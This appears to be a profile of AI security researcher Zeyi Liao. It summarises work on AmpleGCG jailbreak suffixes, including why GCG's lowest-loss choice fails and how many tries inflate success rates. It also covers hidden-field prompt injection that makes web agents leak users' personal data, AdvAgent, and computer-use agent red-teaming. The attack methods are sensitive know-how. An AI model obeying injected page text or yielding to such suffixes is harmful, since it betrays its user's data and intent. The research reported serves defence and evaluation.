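# Zeyi Liao: career and research in AI security

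## Who is Zeyi Liao, and what path led to AI security?

Zeyi Liao is a doctoral student in computer science at The Ohio State University who studies how attackers can misuse AI systems, especially those that act on a user's behalf. Liao works under Huan Sun, a professor whose group builds such systems and looks for their weaknesses. Liao's best-known first-author papers are about AmpleGCG (2024), a program that writes attack strings against chatbots, and the Environmental Injection Attack (2024), which hides instructions in web pages. More recently, in *RedTeamCUA* (2026), Liao and seven co-authors tested how well an attacker can hijack an AI system that runs a whole computer.

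Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs trained on text to predict and produce language. Their developers train them to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the harmful answer anyway. Some jailbreaks use an adversarial suffix, which is a string, often meaningless to people, that the attacker adds to the end of a request.

A web agent is a language model that carries out tasks on websites by reading pages, clicking and typing. A computer-use agent can use a whole computer, including its files and programs as well as the browser. Both read a lot of content written by strangers, which exposes them to indirect prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent reads while working for its user. Researchers who test such attacks start from a threat model, their stated assumptions about what the attacker knows,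 controls and wants. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attack succeeds by the study's own definition. Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission or in isolation, to find its weaknesses.

### From electronic engineering to language models

Liao earned a bachelor's degree in electronic engineering at Beijing Jiaotong University between August 2016 and May 2020, with a first-class scholarship in each of the last three years, according to a CV last updated on 22 October 2024 (Liao, 2024). Liao then did independent research at the same university from August 2020 to May 2021, before studying for a master's in electronic and computer engineering at the University of Southern California from August 2021 to May 2023. From August 2022, Liao was also a research assistant there to Xiang Ren, with whom Liao began to publish on language models.

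The collaboration is a little older than the post. dblp, a bibliography of computer science, lists a preprint of their first joint paper, RobustLR, from May 2022. Soumya Sanyal, Liao and Ren presented it later that year at EMNLP, one of the main conferences on language processing. RobustLR is a diagnostic benchmark, a set of test questions built to locate a fault. It tests deduction, the ability to judge whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules, and checks whether a model's answers stay sound when the logic of the problem changes. A model that has learned to deduce should change its answer only when an edit changes what follows. A model that has only learned which phrasings tend to go with "true" would not do this reliably.

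The other early paper concerns long-tail knowledge, meaning statements uncommon enough that they seldom appear in a model's training data. Liao worked on it with Ren, seven others, and Yejin Choi, a prominent researcher on common sense in language models. They generated such statements systematically by using logical rules to guide the search for them. The preprint came out in November 2023, and EMNLP published the paper in 2024. Liao's CV lists Liao as second author and dblp lists Liao third, behind Yuting Ning, but the CV marks the two as equal contributors. In a news item on a personal home page, Liao concluded from the work that one should always test a model on long-tail data to see what it can really do.

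Neither paper involves an attacker, but both rest on a suspicion that also runs through the later security work, that a good score on ordinary inputs may hide a failure on unusual ones. Adversarial suffixes are extremely unusual inputs, but people search for them deliberately, either to cause harm or to study what an attacker could do.

### Ohio State and the turn to security

Liao started the PhD at Ohio State in August 2023 and, as of the October 2024 CV, expected to finish in May 2028. On the home page, Liao wrote of being nervous and excited at the start, with "little to no experience in the NLP field and computer science" (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language). This somewhat understates Liao's experience, which already included co-writing a paper at a leading NLP conference and spending most of a year as a research assistant in the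 field. But Liao's earlier degrees were both in electronics, so the remark is fair if it refers to formal training. Liao also taught on an introductory artificial intelligence course during the first months at Ohio State.

Sun's research involves building and benchmarking language models and agents, and understanding and reducing their safety risks, according to an OSU NLP Group page whose latest news dates from September 2023. An Ohio State University profile of Sun, which must date from 2025 or later because it lists students who graduated that year, gives examples of both kinds of work. The first includes Mind2Web, an early benchmark for agents meant to work on any website, and SeeAct, a method by which an agent plans its next step from what it sees on the page and then finds the right thing to click. For safety, the profile lists AmpleGCG, the Environmental Injection Attack and RedTeamCUA.

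Liao is first author of all three of those safety projects. Because Sun presents them as the group's record on safety, this is a better measure of Liao's role in the group than the length of a publication list. Combining the two lines of research is also practical, since a group that builds web agents knows where they are fragile, and a student who wants to attack one can find it within the group.

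Liao turned to security quickly, announcing *A Trembling House of Cards?* in January 2024, five months into the PhD. The paper maps known attacks on language models onto agents. Lingbo Mo, then one of Sun's doctoral students, led it, and Liao was second of six authors. AmpleGCG, written by Liao and Sun alone, followed in April, and the Environmental Injection Attack followed in September.

Liao's "ultimate goal" at that point, according to the CV, was to build AI systems that are helpful yet robust and reliable. On the home page, Liao listed two more specific research preferences, marked as subject to change. One was to re-examine and challenge what people in AI take to be "true claims", and the other was to get past surface observations to the mechanism underneath. In August 2024 Liao added that AmpleGCG happened to fit both. That paper had come out four months earlier, so the preferences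 may describe what Liao had found rewarding as much as they set out a plan.

The home page is also out of date. Its newest item is from September 2024, and a copy stored in December 2025 still described Liao as a "second-year PhD student", although the CV's dates put Liao well into the third year by then. The page is good evidence of Liao's thinking in 2024, but not of anything later.

### The Microsoft internship and GUI-Drag

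As an intern at Microsoft Research, Liao worked on making agents more capable. In *Beyond Clicking*, Liao, Lu and colleagues (2026) taught models to select text on a screen by dragging the mouse. They note that Liao did part of this work during the internship but give no dates. The internship was most likely in 2025, because Liao's October 2024 CV doesn't list an internship and the team built its data with o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Yadong Lu, a principal researcher at Microsoft Research in Redmond who works on computer-use agents, led the project.

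Grounding is the technical problem of turning an instruction into an exact action on the screen. For a click, the model has to output one point. For a drag, it has to output a start and an end, and if either is off by a word, the wrong text gets selected. Dragging matters because a lot of office work begins with it. Many programs offer highlighting or commenting only after the user has selected something. Yet most training data for grounding comes from web pages, whose code gives the position of a button or a whole paragraph but not where a particular sentence begins. Web pages also tend to have little text. In UGround, a dataset of roughly 700,000 pages, fewer than one screenshot in a hundred had enough text to be useful.

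Liao and colleagues made their own dataset, GUI-Drag (GUI stands for graphical user interface, the windows and buttons on a screen). They gathered about 30,000 screenshots dense with text, two thirds of them from documents laid out like academic papers. For each screenshot, o4-mini wrote instructions and picked out the passage each one referred to. The instructions identified passages by position, wording, appearance or topic. Character-recognition software then located every word on the screen, which gave the coordinates for the start and end of the drag. o4-mini checked that each marked passage matched its instruction, and people spot-checked about 5% of the results. That left 161,000 training examples.

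For testing, the team built ScreenDrag, a benchmark of 5,333 examples that human annotators marked up from 110 documents in Word, PowerPoint and PDF readers. Under its strictest measure, exact selection, the model must start and end on the right words and within three pixels of the right spots, with an allowance for the way most software snaps a selection to the end of a line.

The smaller of the two models they trained, with 3 billion parameters, did this in 38.1% of cases, compared with 20.0% for the best earlier model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. That difference is the headline gain of 18 percentage points. The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, succeeded in 33.1% of cases, though its misses tended to be smaller. Computer-use agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, in versions since superseded, scored 16.0% and 18.1%.

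The scoring understates the gap in one respect, because exact selection counts only the cases in which a model dragged at all, and the older models often clicked when the instruction called for a drag. Anthropic's agent dragged in fewer than half the cases. When the team added a hint that dragging was needed, it dragged in 96.9% of cases, but its exact selection rate slipped to 16.6%, so it had trouble with its aim as well as its choice of action. However, the team designed both the training data and the test, using the same kinds of instruction in each, which gives its own models an advantage. The best of them still failed more than six times in ten overall, and more than three times in four on tightly packed text.

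Liao and colleagues built the 7-billion-parameter model by further training Jedi-7B, a public model that had learned mainly to click. This took around 350 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, on top of the 1,920 hours used to train Jedi-7B. Anyone who starts from Jedi-7B avoids repeating those 1,920 hours. The team also mixed in a tenth of Jedi's original training data so that the new model would not forget how to click, and they report that its performance on standard clicking tests held up.

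The team also ran a test on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, where they found three tasks that called for dragging. OpenAI's o3 model completed all three when it gave the instructions and the 7-billion-parameter model handled the mouse, but it completed none alone. The OpenAI and Anthropic agents each completed two, often by triple- or quadruple-clicking to select a sentence or paragraph. Three tasks are too few to rank the agents, but they show that a planner as strong as o3 could fail because it lacked a fairly simple skill.

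*Beyond Clicking* is on the website of ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. It is part of the group's work on capabilities but is about the same class of agent that Liao attacked in RedTeamCUA.

### Other co-authored work

Liao has co-authored many papers that other people led. The table lists the main ones that are not about security attacks, with author order and venue mostly as listed on dblp on 22 November 2025.

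| Work | Subject | Liao's place | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatCounselor | A language model for mental health support | 5th of 6 | CIKM 2023 |
| AttributionBench | Whether models can judge if a source supports a statement | 3rd of 4 | Findings of ACL 2024 |
| MLCommons AI Safety Benchmark v0.5 | A shared set of safety tests for AI systems | One of nearly 100 | Preprint, 2024 |
| Joint reward and policy learning | Training on demonstrations and human preferences together | 3rd of 7 | ICLR 2025 |
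| ScienceAgentBench | Agents doing data-driven scientific work | 8th of 20 | ICLR 2025 |
| Mind2Web 2 | Agents that search the web, with other agents as judges | 19th of 26 | Preprint, 2025 |
| Agent Learning via Early Experience | How agents can learn from their own experience | 5th of 30 | Preprint, 2025 |

In computer science, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last has usually supervised it. A place in the middle of a long author list is weak evidence of what a person contributed. The author list from MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that runs shared tests for AI, is mostly alphabetical, so Liao's position on it is not evidence of Liao's contribution.

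The paper on joint learning is the exception, since Liao's CV marks it as an equal contribution with Siliang Zeng, the second author. Developers commonly train a model on demonstrations, which are full written examples of good answers, and then separately on preferences, which are people's judgements of which of two answers is better. This paper combines the two. It was Liao's first work in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and in June 2024 Liao wrote of hoping to explore the field further.

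### Work in 2026 and present position

The newest paper, *SafePred* (February 2026), presents a defence for computer-use agents, a guardrail system that checks each action before the agent takes it. Liao is the second of six authors, and the lead author, Yurun Chen, is at Zhejiang University in China.

Existing guardrails check whether an action looks safe now. Chen and colleagues targeted actions that look safe but cause damage later. In their example, an agent setting up a programming project changes the computer's own version of the Python language to get the code running. The project works, but other software that relied on the old version breaks, and repairing it may mean reinstalling the whole system.

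SafePred handles this by having a language model predict an action's effects on the next screen and on the whole task, then compare the prediction with a list of safety rules. If every action the agent proposes scores above a set level of risk, the guardrail sends back an explanation and the agent revises its plan. Chen and colleagues report safety scores above 97.6% on two benchmarks, WASP and OS-Harm, and up to 21.4% better task performance on WASP than guardrails that assess only the present. They also trained a small model to make the predictions with less computation, using 1,500 samples from OS-Harm. A good result for that model on OS-Harm would therefore be weak evidence of how well it works on unfamiliar tasks.

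SafePred is also the latest dated paper to list Liao's affiliation, which is Ohio State. An account page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, still listed Liao in the OSU NLP Group in May 2026, though people often keep such memberships after they move on. Neither source mentions an internship in 2026. The latest firm evidence places Liao at Ohio State in February 2026, a little over two years before the PhD completion date on the CV.

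## What did Liao's work on jailbreak suffixes find?

Liao and Sun's *AmpleGCG* (2024) examines an earlier attack, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023. For each harmful request, GCG starts with a random suffix and changes it a little at a time. At every step it scores a batch of candidates by their loss, which is lower the more likely the model is to begin by agreeing, and keeps the best one. After hundreds of steps it returns the suffix with the lowest loss and discards the rest. Liao and Sun asked whether loss was a good way to choose a suffix, and how many of the discarded ones worked.

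### Why the lowest loss can pick a failure

GCG steers the model towards a fixed opening in which it agrees to help. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to this opening, and it breaks down word by word (strictly, by tokens, which are words or pieces of words):

loss = −log p(word 1) − log p(word 2 | word 1) − … − log p(word n | all earlier words)

Every term in the loss after the first is calculated as if the model had already written the earlier words. For example, if the opening has 20 words, one suffix might give the first word a probability of 1% and each later word 99%, for an average loss of 0.24 per word. Another might give every word 75%, for an average of 0.29. GCG would choose the first suffix, even though the model would almost never start with the right word. If the model starts with "Sorry" instead, it tends to keep refusing, because each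 new word depends on the words before it.

Liao and Sun saw this pattern in suffixes that had a low loss but failed against Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta. They fed the model the agreeable opening one word at a time and checked how highly it ranked the correct next word. The correct word was ranked at or near the top at almost every position except the first. Giving the first few words extra weight in the loss didn't solve the problem, so they kept every candidate suffix from the search and tried them all.

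Liao and Sun tested this on 30 requests from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, the suffix GCG selected succeeded on 20% of the requests. When they counted a request as broken if any candidate suffix worked, the success rate rose to 77%. In a second version, where GCG searched for one suffix that would work on many requests, counting any successful candidate raised the rate from 23% to 83%.

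The rise from about 20% to about 80% reflects both a new way of choosing suffixes and many more tries. In the first version, an average of about 12,000 candidates worked for each request the team broke, though many were near-copies. Liao and Sun also acknowledge that suffixes with a lower loss were more likely to work, so the loss is useful but too imprecise for picking a single suffix. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, made a fairer comparison by fixing the number of candidates at 100. Choosing only the candidates with the lowest loss gave a success rate of about 78%, while mixing low-loss candidates with others from different points in the search gave 86%. This supports Liao and Sun's finding, but with an advantage of 8 percentage points rather than 60.

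### How 5.5% of tries becomes 99% of requests

Liao and Sun then trained a language model, AmpleGCG, on suffixes that had worked, so that it could produce new ones for any request. They tried 200 of its suffixes on each of 100 test requests, and for 99% of the requests Llama-2-7B-Chat gave at least one answer that their judges counted as harmful. AmpleGCG produced 200 suffixes in about four seconds, whereas GCG needed hours of computing.

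The gain in success is harder to judge than the gain in speed. GCG's request-by-request search scored 16%, but it was bound to do badly because Liao and Sun deliberately included 56 requests on which all its candidates had failed. A better comparison is with the search that fits each suffix to many requests at once, where 257 suffixes together reached 94%.

On average, 11 of AmpleGCG's 200 suffixes worked for each request, so about 5.5% of tries succeeded. The rate is 99% because one success is enough. If every try has the same independent chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

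1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that refuses 99 times out of 100 has an 87% chance of giving in at least once in 200 tries, so it could look almost defenceless on this measure.

The effect of extra tries depends on how evenly the weaknesses are spread. Rajput and Subramanyam (2026), in *SALSA*, built a faster successor to AmpleGCG and tested it on a larger Llama 2 model. The attack succeeded on 5% of requests with one try, 48% with 15 and 96% with 100. The formula predicts 54% and 99%, so repetition explains nearly all of the rise. By contrast, *Climbing the Hill* (2026) tested a different kind of attack on agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, and success rose from 2.9% with one try to only 7.3% with ten, where the formula predicts about 25%.

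A high success rate over many tries matters most when the attacker can try hundreds of times, recognise a success and continue without being stopped. Someone running an open model on their own machine can do this. Someone using a commercial chatbot is less able to, because the operator can notice 200 versions of one harmful request and suspend the account. The rate also doesn't measure how much the answer would help someone who already has a search engine.

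It can also mislead in comparisons between attacks. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) put 160 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 times each, with no jailbreak and on a setting that made its answers highly random. They got at least one "success" on 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that many of the 160 requests were mild, so the 83% would probably not carry over to AdvBench. But Liao and Sun reported no such baseline, and they compared 200 tries by AmpleGCG with single tries by some rival attacks, so part of AmpleGCG's lead over those attacks must come from repetition.

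### How the judges change the numbers

Liao and Sun used two automatic judges for the Llama 2 tests, a search for typical refusal phrases and a model called Beaver-Cost, and counted a success only when both agreed. Such judges often misclassify answers that neither refuse nor help, for example one that discusses the gibberish in the suffix. These errors accumulate over many tries, just as real successes do. By the formula above, a judge that wrongly marks one harmless answer in a hundred as a success would count a useless attack as successful on 87% of requests after 200 tries.

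The actual error was much smaller. In *AmpleGCG-Plus*, Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) rescored AmpleGCG, counting a success only if a second, stricter judge agreed. Its success rate on the 100 requests fell from 99% to 90%, and the average number of working suffixes fell from 11 to 7. Checking only for refusal phrases produces a larger error. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured a 93% success rate for GCG on a small model this way, compared with 63% when GPT-4o was the judge.

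For OpenAI's models, Liao and Sun added two stricter judges and checked by hand the answers that these flagged. A version of AmpleGCG trained on suffixes from four open models reached a 99% success rate on GPT-3.5, but only 6% on GPT-4 with 200 tries. Liao and Sun report using 50 requests in this test, so the 99% can't be exact, but the attack clearly worked on nearly all of them.

### AmpleGCG-Plus

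Vishal Kumar and Liao contributed equally to the follow-up, with Jaylen Jones and Sun as co-authors. For the version aimed at Llama 2, they trained on about 5 million suffixes instead of 58,000 and used the stricter judge to decide which suffixes had worked. Success on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 100 tries rose from 81% to 90% under the stricter scoring.

On GPT-4, the success rate with 200 tries rose from 6% to 12%, and to 22% when the team added a short agreeable phrase. The test used 50 requests, so these rates represent 3, 6 and 11 successful requests, and the improvement is based on few cases. The judge that filtered the training data also helped score the results, which may have slightly favoured the new model.

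Kumar and colleagues also tried AmpleGCG-Plus against circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to resemble the activity behind harmful answers. The attack failed on all 100 test requests. They then tested all 520 AdvBench requests, with 200 tries each, and the attack succeeded on 10. Of the 104,000 tries, 65 succeeded, and 22 of those 65 suffixes were already in the training data. Kumar and colleagues cite evidence that circuit breakers also make a model refuse more harmless requests. In 2024, Liao and Sun reported that their attack could usually get past a simpler defence, a filter meant to catch unnatural text.

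### Whether such suffixes still work

In November 2026, Rajput and Subramanyam reported that SALSA succeeded on 45% of requests to GPT-4o with 100 tries, the highest recent figure for one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models. AmpleGCG-Plus succeeded on at most 22% in the same test, close to the 18% that Kumar and colleagues had found with 200 tries. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this is evidence that the attack has improved, but not that current models are vulnerable to it.

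GCG has done worse on some newer open models. Tan and colleagues report a success rate of 4% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, though 12% on requests for harmful code. They suggest that models that reason about whether a request is harmful have more trouble recognising harm in code. They also conclude that larger models resist better, but their three models came from different developers and they kept the search short, so size may not be the cause. A low success rate for GCG also doesn't mean a model is safe from gibberish in general. Nurlanov and colleagues list a success rate of 9% for GCG on Llama 3 and 93% for their own search method.

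For closed models of the GPT-5 generation, the best evidence comes from attacks on agents. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested GCG strings that had worked on a small open model against larger models. The strings succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Jailbreak rates could be higher, because hijacking an agent requires making it carry out a precise action, which is harder than getting a harmful answer. Readable instructions written by another language model succeeded on GPT-5 in nearly 5% of tries, which suggests that gibberish strings are no longer an attacker's best option.

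*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) partly explains why some suffixes work across models and others don't. The strongest factor was how far a suffix shifts a model's internal activity away from the direction associated with refusing. A suffix tuned to cause this shift in one model may have little effect on another.

### The argument over releasing the models

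Liao and Sun initially planned not to release AmpleGCG online, because malicious users could quickly use it against both open and commercial models. They intended to share suffixes, and possibly the model, only with verified organisations. They later loosened this policy. On the model's Hugging Face page, they ask users to share their contact details and agree to use it only for safety research. According to a copy of the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open software, access is at the authors' discretion. The AmpleGCG-Plus models came out on 1 August 2024, according to their Hugging Face notes. That same month, Liao announced the raw data, which contains millions of suffixes with their test results.

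Kumar and colleagues argue that this adds little risk because GCG's code and many other jailbreaks were already public, and that defenders need fast tools to produce attacks they can train against. Gray Swan, an AI security company, went further by releasing nanoGCG, an easy-to-use version of GCG that anyone can install. It presents nanoGCG as a way to test a system's robustness.

The objection is that "already public" ignores how much faster attacks have become, since GCG took hours of computing and AmpleGCG takes seconds. Requiring a promise and an email address won't stop a determined attacker, and nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it. Releasing only the data doesn't avoid the problem. Rajput and Subramanyam trained their own generator, SALSA, on just 1,686 suffixes from a collection that Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif had made public in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are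 Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025). Rajput and Subramanyam plan a controlled release of SALSA.

The released models probably add little danger today. Their suffixes were weak even against GPT-4, and someone who has an open model can remove its safety training in other ways, such as further training. The data and the method are a bigger concern because other people can use them to build stronger attacks, as SALSA's results on GPT-4o show.

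## What did the work with Bo Li's group show about web agents?

Jailbreak suffixes reach a model through the user's own message, but attackers can also reach agents by other routes. *A Trembling House of Cards?* (Mo, Liao and colleagues, 2024) maps these routes by dividing an agent into three parts, called Perception, Brain and Action, and describing 12 possible attacks on a fictional assistant.

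Perception covers the text, images and sound the agent takes in. In a shopping task, a seller could post fake reviews or hide a message in a product photo so that the agent recommends a poor product. Brain covers planning and memory, and half of the 12 attacks target it. For example, a website could respond to the agent's actions by asking for the user's password, or an attacker could add biased documents to the database the agent uses as long-term memory. Action covers the use of tools and robot bodies. Someone could alter a tool's documentation so that the agent sends the user's browsing history to a stranger whenever it runs a search.

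Mo and colleagues also warn that an agent's planning can disguise a harmful instruction. An instruction to send out the user's address looks suspicious, but an agent might split it into opening a profile, finding the address and sending some text, each of which looks routine.

The paper contains no experiments, so it can guide what to test but can't show how often an attack would work. Liao and Mo later tested one of its scenarios, the deceptive website.

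### Who led which paper

They worked on this with Bo Li, of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of Chicago, and with Chejian Xu, Mintong Kang and Jiawei Zhang from Li's group. The collaboration produced two papers, which share seven authors. Ohio State led the first, on the Environmental Injection Attack (EIA), which appeared at ICLR 2025. dblp lists Liao first, but the paper marks Liao and Mo as equal contributors. Li's group led the second, *AdvAgent*, which appeared at ICML 2025, another leading machine-learning conference. Xu is its first author and Liao is fourth of eight.

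### What the attacker controls and wants

In *EIA*, Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested whether an environmental injection attack could make a web agent give away its user's personal data. This attack is an indirect prompt injection that the attacker adapts to look like part of the web page.

In their threat model, the attacker can change a website's pages but doesn't know what the user has asked for or what the agent has done so far. This could happen if one of the site's developers is dishonest or unknowingly uses a tampered-with software library. Later critics say the threat model gives the attacker too much control. The attack must let the agent finish its task, because a failed booking, for example, could make the user suspicious.

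The attacker tries to obtain either a single item of personal data, such as an email address or card number, or the user's full request, which for a flight might include the route, date and email address.

Ordinary web attacks can already copy whatever a visitor types into a form, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that these would also get single items from an agent. But the user's full request to the agent is not normally typed into the page, so stealing it is the more novel result, even though it succeeded much less often.

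### Why SeeAct's two stages fail differently

The team attacked SeeAct, the web agent from Sun's group, which chooses each action in two stages:

description = π₁(screenshot, task, earlier actions)

action = π₂(screenshot, page code, description, task, earlier actions)

In the first stage (π₁), the model uses a screenshot of the page to describe the next step in words, such as typing the recipient's name into the name box. In the second (π₂), it matches that description to an element in the page's code, which can include elements that never appear on screen.

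An invisible form field can therefore cause an error in only the second stage. The model correctly decides to type the name but picks the attacker's field instead of the real one. The field sends the name to the attacker and disappears, and the agent continues with the task.

The team never obtained the full request with invisible fields. The agent sometimes chose the attacker's field, but it still typed only the single item it had decided on in the first stage. To change that decision, the team had to make the attacker's text faintly visible so that it appeared in the screenshot. This sometimes worked, but an observant user could notice the text.

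### The experiment

Liao and colleagues selected 177 action steps involving personal data from Mind2Web, a dataset of 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites. They used saved copies of the pages and made-up personal details. An attack counted as a success only if the agent chose the attacker's field and the text it typed there matched the right data almost exactly.

They ran SeeAct with three models: GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, and two open models from the Llava family.

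| Model | Correct steps with no attack | Highest attack success, one item | Highest attack success, full request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 78% | 70% | 16% |
| Llava-1.6-Qwen-72B | 55% | 49% | 0% |
| Llava-1.6-Mistral-7B | 10% | 16% | 0% |

The 70% is the best result from 24 combinations of injection method and position on the page. The average for GPT-4V across all 24 was about 42%. The method that reached 70% when placed close to the real field fell to 4% at the far end of the page. Someone who controls the page can choose the position, so 70% is a reasonable guide to what a careful attacker could achieve.

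All these rates are per action step. Each test started with the agent on the right page and the earlier steps already done, whereas an agent on a live site might go wrong before getting that far. But a task that calls for personal data several times gives the attacker several chances. Liao and colleagues list the lack of tests on whole tasks as a limitation.

They also concluded that more capable models are more vulnerable, but the evidence for this is weak because they tested only three models, one of which could barely use a website. Yang, Ci and Shou (2025) later found evidence against it in *In-Context Defense in Computer Agents*, when they repeated the single-item attack on SeeAct with GPT-4o, using nearly the same steps. Without an attack, GPT-4o got 88% of steps right, more than GPT-4V. The attack succeeded against GPT-4o about 42% of the time, compared with 55% to 70% for GPT-4V with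 the field in the same position. A model probably needs some skill for this attack to work on it, but a more capable model isn't necessarily more vulnerable.

### Why warnings and scanners failed

Liao and colleagues tried three versions of a standing instruction telling the agent to be careful and watch for injected content. The attack success rates barely changed. The researchers suggest that the attacker's text looked like ordinary guidance on a form, and that the model lacked a clear standard for what a normal website should contain.

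VirusTotal, a widely used malware-scanning service, flagged none of the altered pages. The agent's behaviour would not have revealed the attack either, because the agent nearly always took the correct next step after leaking the data.

Yang and colleagues found that plain warnings made matters slightly worse with GPT-4o. They got much better results by giving the model worked examples of a few attacked pages, with the reasoning needed to spot the attack, and having it look for risks before planning its action. This cut the attack's success by about three quarters on average, while correct steps on clean pages fell only from 88% to 85%. However, they wrote the examples with these attacks in mind, so the results are little evidence of how well the method would handle a new one.

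### Autonomy against supervision

An attacker has no need to hide anything from people if nobody is watching the agent. A user who watches every page can easily spot clumsy attacks, but the agent then saves the user much less effort. Liao and colleagues suggest adjusting supervision to the task. An agent could look things up freely but ask permission before it enters personal data.

They raise several problems with their own suggestion. Someone who asks an agent to book a flight while driving can't supervise it. A search can also be private, so a task with no card number or address in it may still need protection. People miss things even when paying attention, particularly if the attacker puts the text at the bottom of a page they never scroll through.

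Asking the user for permission would also work better when the attack targets the entire request than when it targets a detail such as an email address. Users would probably object if they saw that the agent was about to type the whole request into a form. They would probably let it type an email address, because the task requires one and only the field is wrong.

The team's automatic method for altering pages often left odd white space that a careful user could notice, so they tailored the attack to five pages, one of which needed extra work by hand. The altered pages looked almost the same as the originals, and the agent leaked data on four of the five. Presenting *EIA* at ICLR, Liao (2025) showed slides of two web pages and asked the audience which was contaminated. The paper has no controlled test with users, so its claim that people would miss a well-made attack rests on the team's judgement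 and these examples.

### Protection before and after a website goes live

Before a site goes live, its owners could scan it for planted text as well as malicious code. Liao and colleagues call for new tools to do this, because a simple filter for suspicious words would miss text that reads like normal guidance. Another simple option, removing every invisible element, would break many legitimate sites that use them for purposes such as animation.

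Once a site is live, protection has to come from the agent. Warnings failed, and so did checking whether the agent still works normally. Developers can train a model to give its user's instructions priority over anything it reads, but Liao and colleagues argue that an agent needs some of the guidance on a page, such as labels that explain what fields are for. An agent that ignored all of it would be safer but worse at using websites. They offer no complete defence.

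### AdvAgent

In *AdvAgent*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked whether an attacker could automate this kind of attack against an agent whose underlying model is hidden, and use it to change what the agent does. In one example, a user asks for Microsoft shares and the agent enters Nvidia instead.

On 200 test tasks in finance, medicine, housing and cooking, the attack succeeded in 97.5% of action steps with GPT-4V and 99.8% with Gemini 1.5, again measured per step. The best rival method reached 64% with GPT-4V and 28% with Gemini. Three kinds of defensive prompt reduced the rate on Gemini only to about 89%, and nearly all of that drop came from the finance tasks.

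These rates depend on the attacker being able to test attacks on the target agent beforehand. When Xu and colleagues tried attacks on Gemini 1.5 that had worked on GPT-4V, only 18% succeeded. An attacker who doesn't know which agent will visit a page would therefore do much worse than these rates suggest.

The paper builds on Liao and Mo's work, since it takes its attack scenarios from EIA and also tests SeeAct on Mind2Web tasks.

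### What later studies confirmed and what they found missing

Newer models have replaced every model tested in the two papers. The most recent results are in *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on nine simulated websites and checked whether the attacker's goal had been met when the agent finished. When the researchers planted a button or link on a page, agents running GPT-4o followed it 75% of the time and those running Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed it 69% of the time. The rates for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were only 4% and 2%. However, the test used lures such as pop-ups and adverts, so it doesn't show how the new models would handle a disguised form field.

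ANGLER also shows that the success rate for a single step of an attack can overstate some dangers. Across all eight models, agents followed 52% of the planted pop-ups, but only 17% of the pop-up attacks achieved their final goal. This does not apply to data leaks, because the harm is done as soon as the agent types into the wrong field.

Other studies have found that agents besides SeeAct leak data. *Context manipulation attacks* (2025) reports that undefended versions of the web agents Browser-use and Agent-E leaked private information in more than 80% of tests. Prompt-based defences helped against ordinary injections but not against attacks that altered the agent's stored plan. In *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 leaked the user's login details in at least 96% of trials, and those running GPT-5.4 did so in 40%. Stronger instructions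 helped some of the GPT systems but made little difference to the Claude ones.

Results for a single model can vary widely between studies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked login details in every trial of that study, but in *AgentDyn* (2026) each of four kinds of injection succeeded against it at most 3% of the time. Three of the four were standard templates, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. A low success rate for familiar attacks is therefore poor evidence that an agent can resist an attack designed for its surroundings. Designing attacks in this way was the main idea behind EIA.

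Li's group has continued this work without Liao. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), including core contributors Xu, Kang and Zhang, attacked agents in more than 50 simulated environments. They found that planting instructions in an agent's tools or add-on skills was more effective than planting them in its surroundings. They also concluded that defensive prompts are not enough and that developers need controls outside the model.

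EIA's tests also start after the agent has reached the bad page. *MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the earlier step, whether a model accepts a malicious link. Across 12 models, disguised links succeeded between 33% and nearly 100% of the time. Leaving out this step matters less when the attacker has compromised a site the user already trusts, because the agent doesn't have to be lured there. The attack also doesn't transfer easily to phone apps. According to *MobileProbe* (2026), Android's separation between apps largely prevents outsiders from planting invisible elements.

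## How did Liao's later work test agents that control a computer?

The Environmental Injection Attack (EIA) assumes that the attacker can change a website's own pages. In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jaylen Jones, Linxi Jiang and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and name EIA among the studies that make it. Real sites restrict who can edit a page, so most attackers can write only where ordinary users can, such as in a forum comment, a chat message or a shared file. In RedTeamCUA, the attacker can only add text in those places.

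Liao, Jones and Jiang share first authorship. The paper first came out in May 2025, and ICLR 2026 accepted it as an oral presentation. It focuses on attacks that start on a web page and end with damage to the user's computer. Earlier test environments covered only websites, replaced the screen with simulated tools, or gave the agent a browser with open access to the live internet, where a successful attack could hurt someone.

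### The test environment and its 864 cases

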